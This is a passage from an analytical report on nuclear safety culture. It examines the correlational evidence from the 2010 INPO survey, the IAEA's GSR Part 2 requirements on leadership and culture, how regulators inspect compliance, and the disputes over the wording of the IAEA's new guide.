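INPO based the traits on experience, which it believed had shown that shortfalls in them contribute significantly to events at plants. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for a statistical link between the two, using an INPO survey from the summer of 2010, more than two years before INPO published the ten traits. The survey's 110 statements came from INPO's 2004 principles, the IAEA, the NRC's inspection programme, earlier surveys and industry experts. Workers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

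INPO invited 6,333 randomly chosen people, and 2,876 gave usable answers. They worked at 63 sites, or 97% of those with operating plants in the United States. The researchers took a random half of the answers and looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer in similar ways. They found nine groups, or factors:

- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
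- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- the priority of safety
- the quality of training

They then cut the survey to 60 statements and used the other half of the answers to confirm that the nine factors still fitted adequately. Twenty of the 60 statements are about management commitment, so it has a large influence on the overall score.

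Morrow and colleagues averaged the scores at each site and compared them with 11 measures of performance, first for 2010 and then for 2011. The table gives the correlation (r) between each measure and the overall score. A negative number means sites with higher scores had fewer problems, and "ns" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Measure of performance | r in 2010 | r in 2011 |
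|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that site personnel reported to the NRC | −0.21 (ns) | −0.36 |
| All inspection findings that the NRC linked to safety culture | −0.39 | −0.20 (ns) |
| Findings about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 (ns) |
| Findings about identifying and resolving problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Recurring themes in findings that still worried the NRC | −0.23 (ns) | −0.26 |
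| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (ns) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (ns) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (ns) | −0.31 |
| Rate of workplace accidents | 0.01 (ns) | −0.25 (ns) |

The overall score correlated significantly with six measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is linearly associated with the other. For unplanned shutdowns, this share was 0.37², or about 14%, in 2010 and 0.27², or about 7%, in 2011. Most of the variation in shutdowns between sites therefore had no linear relationship with their culture scores.

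These results are typical of such research. Morrow and colleagues cite pooled studies from other industries that found correlations between safety culture and accidents or injuries ranging from −0.22 to −0.39. They also describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006), which found that a group's safety climate influenced its members' motivation, which in turn influenced their behaviour. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but safety climate did not directly predict accidents.

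Personal responsibility had the highest average score of the nine factors, 6.54 out of 7, but correlated significantly with performance in only four of 22 comparisons. One of its statements was "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Nearly everyone agrees with such a statement about themselves, so the answers hardly distinguish one site from another. They express what Schein calls an espoused value. This is a weakness of the questions, and does not show that personal accountability, the first of INPO's traits, is unimportant.

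The evidence was stronger for questioning attitude. At plants where staff saw less of it, more people took their concerns to the NRC, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggested that people report to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own handling of problems. INSAG-15's view that many near-miss reports can be a good sign is compatible with this, because those reports stay within the plant.

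### Cause, chance and rare accidents

The 2010 correlations cannot show whether culture affected performance. Workers answered the survey in the middle of the year, when some of the shutdowns had probably already happened. People at a site with several recent shutdowns might have rated its culture lower because of them.

The 2011 results may reflect how well each plant was already run, although they seem stronger because the survey came first. A badly run plant may have many shutdowns in both years, and its staff may give it a low survey score in between. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare sites that performed equally well in 2010 and see whether those with higher scores did better in 2011. Morrow and colleagues did not do this. Their follow-up regressions, which estimate how well several factors together account for a result, included the nine culture factors but not earlier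 performance.

In those regressions, the factors together explained 48% of the variation in concerns reported to the NRC in 2011 and 27% of the variation in chemical impurities. The results for the other nine measures in 2011 were not significant at the 5% level. Nine factors will fit some of the variation among 63 sites by chance. After the standard adjustment for this, the figure for concerns falls from 48% to 39%, the figure for impurities from 27% to 15%, and the figure for unplanned shutdowns in 2011 from 20% to 6%.

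The regressions are also a poor guide to which factors matter most, because the factors overlap so much. For example, management commitment and decision-making had a correlation of 0.93. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011), a study for the NRC, likewise found that problems with trust, accountability, respect and fairness tend to occur together.

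Chance is a smaller problem for the overall score. Of the 22 tests in the table, 13 were significant, compared with about one expected by luck if culture and performance were unrelated. But any single result could still be luck. Under a strict correction that divides the 5% threshold by 22, only two results would remain significant, those for all inspection findings in 2010 and chemical impurities in 2011. Some of the changes between the years are also too small to mean much. For example, the correlation with recurring themes in findings became significant by moving from −0.23 to −0.26.

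Some of the performance measures are partly judgements about culture. If a worker does maintenance without an approved work order, an NRC inspector may attribute this to a wider weakness in how the plant controls work. A correlation between survey results and such findings shows mainly that workers and inspectors tend to agree. Unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they depend less on anyone's opinion.

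Even these measures are substitutes for severe accidents, which are too rare to analyse in this way. A plant can also do well on them while a serious danger grows. The hole at Davis-Besse caused no problems while the reactor was running, so a count of unplanned shutdowns would not have revealed it.

Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, which owned the survey data. Morrow and Koves also served on the advisory groups that developed the ten traits. Their employers had an interest in showing that safety culture matters, although the three reported the weak results and called their findings exploratory.

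The survey supports the general idea of safety culture better than it supports INPO's list of traits. The analysis found no separate factor for work processes, respect or the resolution of problems, though each has its own trait on the list. The NRC took the survey's factors as support for the traits from its 2010 workshop. Yet many of the survey's statements came from INPO and the NRC, and the analysis could find only themes that the statements covered.

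It is also uncertain whether strengthening the traits would make a plant safer. Branch and Olson found no simple way to improve a safety culture, and reported that attempts to change established organizations frequently fail. Because the workers took the survey only once, Morrow and colleagues could not tell whether performance improved at sites where the culture improved. They recommended repeating the survey over several years alongside annual measures of performance.

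## Safety culture in the IAEA's safety standards since 2016

In 2016 the IAEA used its safety standards to give managers explicit duties to foster a safety culture and have it assessed. INPO's traits and the NRC's policy statement, by contrast, describe a good safety culture but do not require anyone to have one.

### Whom the standards bind

The IAEA's safety standards have three ranks. At the top, the Fundamental Safety Principles (2006) state in general terms what safety requires. Under Principle 3, organizations whose work creates radiation risks must establish and sustain effective leadership and management for safety. Safety requirements come next and use the word "shall". *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 2, contains the requirements that support Principle 3. Safety guides use "should" and recommend ways to meet the requirements. The guide to GSR Part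 2 is *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (May 2026).

The requirements in GSR Part 2 are written as "shall" statements, but the IAEA's safety standards bind only the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the IAEA assists. Any other plant has to follow GSR Part 2 only if its government or regulator adopts the requirements.

### Leadership and management

GSR Part 2 replaced GS-R-3, a 2006 standard on management systems. A management system is an organization's formal structure, processes, responsibilities and resources for reaching its goals. GS-R-3 already required organizations to use this system to support a strong safety culture, but it contained little about leadership. The IAEA planned the revision in April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, but its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* for the new standard gives a wider restructuring of the safety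 standards as the reason.

GSR Part 2 contains 14 requirements, nine of them about management.

| Requirements | Subject | What they demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responsibility | The licensee, starting with senior management, protects people and the environment from radiation |
| 2 | Leadership | Managers demonstrate leadership for safety and commitment to it |
| 3–11 | Management | Senior managers run a single management system that covers goals, resources, documents, processes and suppliers |
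| 12 | Culture | Everyone fosters a strong safety culture |
| 13–14 | Assessment | The organization measures and improves its management system, and senior managers have leadership and safety culture assessed |

GSR Part 2 defines leadership as using one's abilities to give people direction and influence their commitment to safety through shared goals, values and behaviour. It defines management as "a formal, authorized function" for ensuring that the organization runs efficiently and that people complete work as planned. A supervisor manages by assigning technicians to a pump repair, and leads by convincing them that the repair is worth a day's lost production. Under GSR Part 2, managers at every level are expected to do both. The distinction has been hard to apply. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting for Nuclear Leadership*, the information sheet for a November 2026 meeting, member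 states have repeatedly asked since 2016 what nuclear leadership means and how it differs from management.

Paragraph 3.1 turns INSAG-4's definition into a duty for senior managers, who must establish, advocate and adhere to an approach that gives safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. INSAG-4 had used almost the same words to describe the effect of a safety culture, without specifying who had to bring it about. Adhering to the approach is the most demanding part of the duty, because a director who signs a safety policy and then ignores it has still established and advocated the approach.

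Managers must also support a systemic approach, which treats safety as the product of interactions between technical, human and organizational factors. At Davis-Besse, for example, studying only the corrosion, the signs that staff missed or the company's case for delaying an inspection would not have shown how the three interacted. The IAEA's August 2025 draft of the guide recommends using teams from different disciplines and levels of the organization, where relevant.

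### Fostering and assessing a culture

Under Requirement 12, everyone from senior managers down has to foster a strong safety culture. Paragraph 5.2 lists eight things that managers must "advocate and support":

- a common understanding of safety and safety culture, including the radiation risks of the work
- personal accountability for attitudes and conduct
- trust, collaboration, consultation and communication
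- the reporting of technical, human and organizational problems
- a questioning and learning attitude, and measures against complacency
- the organization's means of improving safety and its culture, using a systemic approach
- safety-oriented decisions in all activities
- the exchange of ideas between safety culture and security culture, the equivalent for protection against theft and sabotage

Most of these aims are broad, but the item on reporting is more specific and includes acknowledging reports promptly and telling staff what was done about them.

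Under Requirement 14, senior managers must commission regular assessments of leadership and safety culture. Self-assessments must cover all levels and functions and use recognized experts, and there must also be an independent assessment. Senior managers must then share the results at all levels and act on them.

Under the IAEA definition that the draft guide quotes, an organization may carry out an independent assessment itself, provided the assessors do not take part directly in the work they assess. Colleagues from another department could therefore qualify, but they might share the basic assumptions of the people who do the work, and those assumptions are the most important thing for an assessment to identify.

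Some of the management requirements also affect culture, though they seldom mention it. INSAG-15 advised plants to write procedures with the people who use them. GSR Part 2 makes part of this advice compulsory by requiring workers to help check safety procedures before first use and review them periodically. Its paragraph 4.14 requires an independent review before decisions significant for safety are made.

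### A cut in maintenance staff

Suppose a plant's owner wants lower costs, and the operator proposes to cut its maintenance technicians from 120 to 90. GSR Part 2 constrains how managers decide on the cut but does not forbid it.

Under Requirement 9, senior managers must determine what skills and resources the plant needs to work safely, and provide them. They therefore have to establish how much maintenance the plant needs before they decide on 90 technicians. Paragraph 4.13 requires the organization to identify and analyse changes that could significantly affect safety, including the cumulative effect of minor ones, so managers would still have to analyse the cuts if they removed ten posts a year for three years. If contractors take over some of the work, the operator remains responsible for safety under paragraph 4.33. Under 4.34, it must also keep enough expertise to specify the work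 and judge the result. The independent review has to take place before the decision, and therefore before the technicians receive notice.

If each technician completes five jobs a week and staff report 540 new jobs a week, a plant with 120 technicians can do 600 jobs a week, which is enough. If the operator cuts the number of technicians to 90, the plant can do only 450, so the backlog grows by 90 jobs a week and reaches 4,680 after a year. Competent reviewers could see this in advance and reject the cut, or ask the operator to show that contractors can do the remaining work.

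If the cut goes ahead anyway, paragraph 5.2 still requires managers to support reporting. But managers whose bonuses depend on a small backlog have a reason to discourage it. If reports fell to 450 a week, the backlog would stop growing while unreported faults accumulated. The draft guide therefore advises senior managers to ensure that performance indicators do not harm safe behaviour. It also asks owners to challenge senior managers on safety and ensure that safety remains the overriding priority. In the next assessment under Requirement 14, assessors might discover that faults are going unreported, provided the technicians trust them enough to say so.

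### What an inspector can check

INSAG-15 held that safety culture cannot be directly regulated. GSR Part 2 does not strictly contradict this, because it requires people to foster a culture and managers to support it and have it assessed, but does not require staff to hold particular beliefs. When India proposed clearer wording for a sentence in the draft guide about helping to ensure that staff make safe choices, the IAEA acknowledged the limit and kept "help ensure" because "Managers cannot totally ensure" this.

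In the example of the maintenance cut, an inspector could read the analysis, check the reviewers' qualifications and compare the date of the review with the date of the decision. The inspector could also check whether the culture assessment included the night shift and whether managers completed the actions they promised. All of these are artefacts in Schein's sense. The inspector would learn more by asking whether an independent review at the plant had ever changed a decision. If ten years of reviews had all endorsed the managers' proposals, the proposals might all have been sound, or the reviewers might have been afraid to object. The inspector would have to talk to the reviewers to find out.

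Vaguer duties are harder to enforce, since an inspector would struggle to prove that a particular technician had failed to foster a culture. But operators worry that regulators will take broad wording literally. ENISS, which represents European operators, objected to advice that managers seek the support of "all individuals" in setting expectations for behaviour. It thought people were likely to over-interpret the phrase, and the IAEA removed "all".

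National regulators have mostly looked for things they can observe. When the NRC prepared its 2006 changes to inspections, a working group screened possible signs of safety culture. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Components*, the signs had to be unambiguous, within the NRC's remit and possible to inspect with existing techniques. These criteria make findings easier to defend, but they probably exclude assumptions that nobody at a plant has noticed.

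In Britain, Condition 36 of the standard nuclear site licence requires operators to control organizational changes that may affect safety. It is older than GSR Part 2 but has a similar purpose to paragraph 4.13, and it would let an inspector examine the maintenance cut without judging anyone's attitudes. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also judges leadership more broadly. Its annual report of October 2026 called the industry safe and secure but found that improvements in leadership had "not yet been sufficiently embedded", according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). ONR also reported that it had placed the Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" for safety, a step a regulator can take without first proving that a culture breaks a rule.

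An operator could still comply formally without changing its assumptions. TEPCO's safety culture campaign before the Fukushima accident included some of what an inspector would now look for under Requirements 12 and 14. An independent assessor might have noticed TEPCO's assumption that the plant was safe, although Japan's regulator shared it. Adding formal duties could even do harm at plants like the two in Germany, where employees already trusted formal rules to work.

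This problem affects the duty to hold a review before a decision less than the duty to foster a culture, because a competent reviewer with accurate evidence can stop a dangerous staff cut even if the managers who proposed it care little about safety.

### The harmonized model

GSR Part 2 does not describe a good safety culture in detail. The IAEA's 2006 guide on management systems did, under five headings such as "safety is learning driven", and WANO's members had the list of ten traits. The IAEA, INPO, WANO, the NRC and other regulators combined these lists in the IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020).

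The model's ten traits closely follow INPO's. For instance, "personal accountability" became "individual responsibility", and "questioning attitude" kept its name. One attribute of a questioning attitude is that people stop when uncertain, seek advice, and deal with the risks before proceeding. The IAEA wrote the model to be easy to translate and to suit facilities other than power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*.

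The IAEA said the model was not a checklist and recommended that each industry adapt it, but also planned to use it as "additional normative criteria" in its Independent Safety Culture Assessment. Assessors judging a plant against these criteria may find it hard not to use them as a checklist. A shared model spares plants from translating between two sets of terms, as American plants had to do before 2012, but it does not resolve Schein's objection that no single culture is ideal for every organization.

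### The new guide and its disputed wording

The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2019) set out the plan for a new guide to GSR Part 2, with the working name DS513. The IAEA expected to finish the guide by the end of 2020 but published it more than five years later.

Much of the August 2025 draft is practical advice for managers. They should be in the workplace regularly, explain how safety decisions affect people's work, and consider safe behaviour when evaluating staff. The draft also says that people sometimes call the freedom to raise concerns without retaliation a "no-blame culture". This is a poor name, because under INSAG-15's "just" culture, a worker could be safe from punishment for reporting a problem and still be blamed for deliberately causing it.

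The IAEA put the harmonized model in an appendix, which under its drafting rules has the same status as the main text. In the May 2025 review, Germany, Japan and Saudi Arabia objected. Japan pointed out that the traits describe an organization but recommend nothing. Saudi Arabia added that the model's cover says not to cite it as an official publication. Germany complained that the IAEA had rejected all its earlier comments on the traits because the parties to the model had already agreed the wording. The IAEA kept the appendix. When Japan tried again in November, the IAEA agreed to make it an annex, which gives explanations or examples and is not an integral part of a standard.

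Under the main text of the August draft, organizations should set out their expectations in their own safety culture framework. With the model in an annex, a plant should still have a list of traits, but it has more freedom to write one that differs from the model's.

Reviewers also questioned the guide's title. GSR Part 2 uses "culture for safety" in headings and "safety culture" in most of its text, and the IAEA's glossary defines only "safety culture". In May 2025 Saudi Arabia asked the IAEA to state that the two terms mean the same thing or explain the difference. It cited an IAEA leaflet that describes safety culture as one variable among others, such as technology and strategy, and culture for safety as present in all of them. The IAEA rejected the request after an internal discussion and recorded no further reason. In November Argentina proposed using "safety culture" in the title.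 The IAEA replied that "culture for safety" was the newer usage in the field and that the guide had to match GSR Part 2.

This reply did not answer Saudi Arabia's question. The best clue to an answer is paragraph 6.10 of GSR Part 2, which describes the organizational culture for safety as the organization's culture "as it relates to safety". On that reading, the newer term fits closely with Schein's view that an organization has one culture, which may help or hinder safety. The difference could affect what assessors examine. At the plant that cut its maintenance staff, an assessor of "safety culture" might ask technicians whether they follow procedures and report faults, while an assessor of "culture for safety" would have more reason to ask the finance department how it arrived at 90 technicians.
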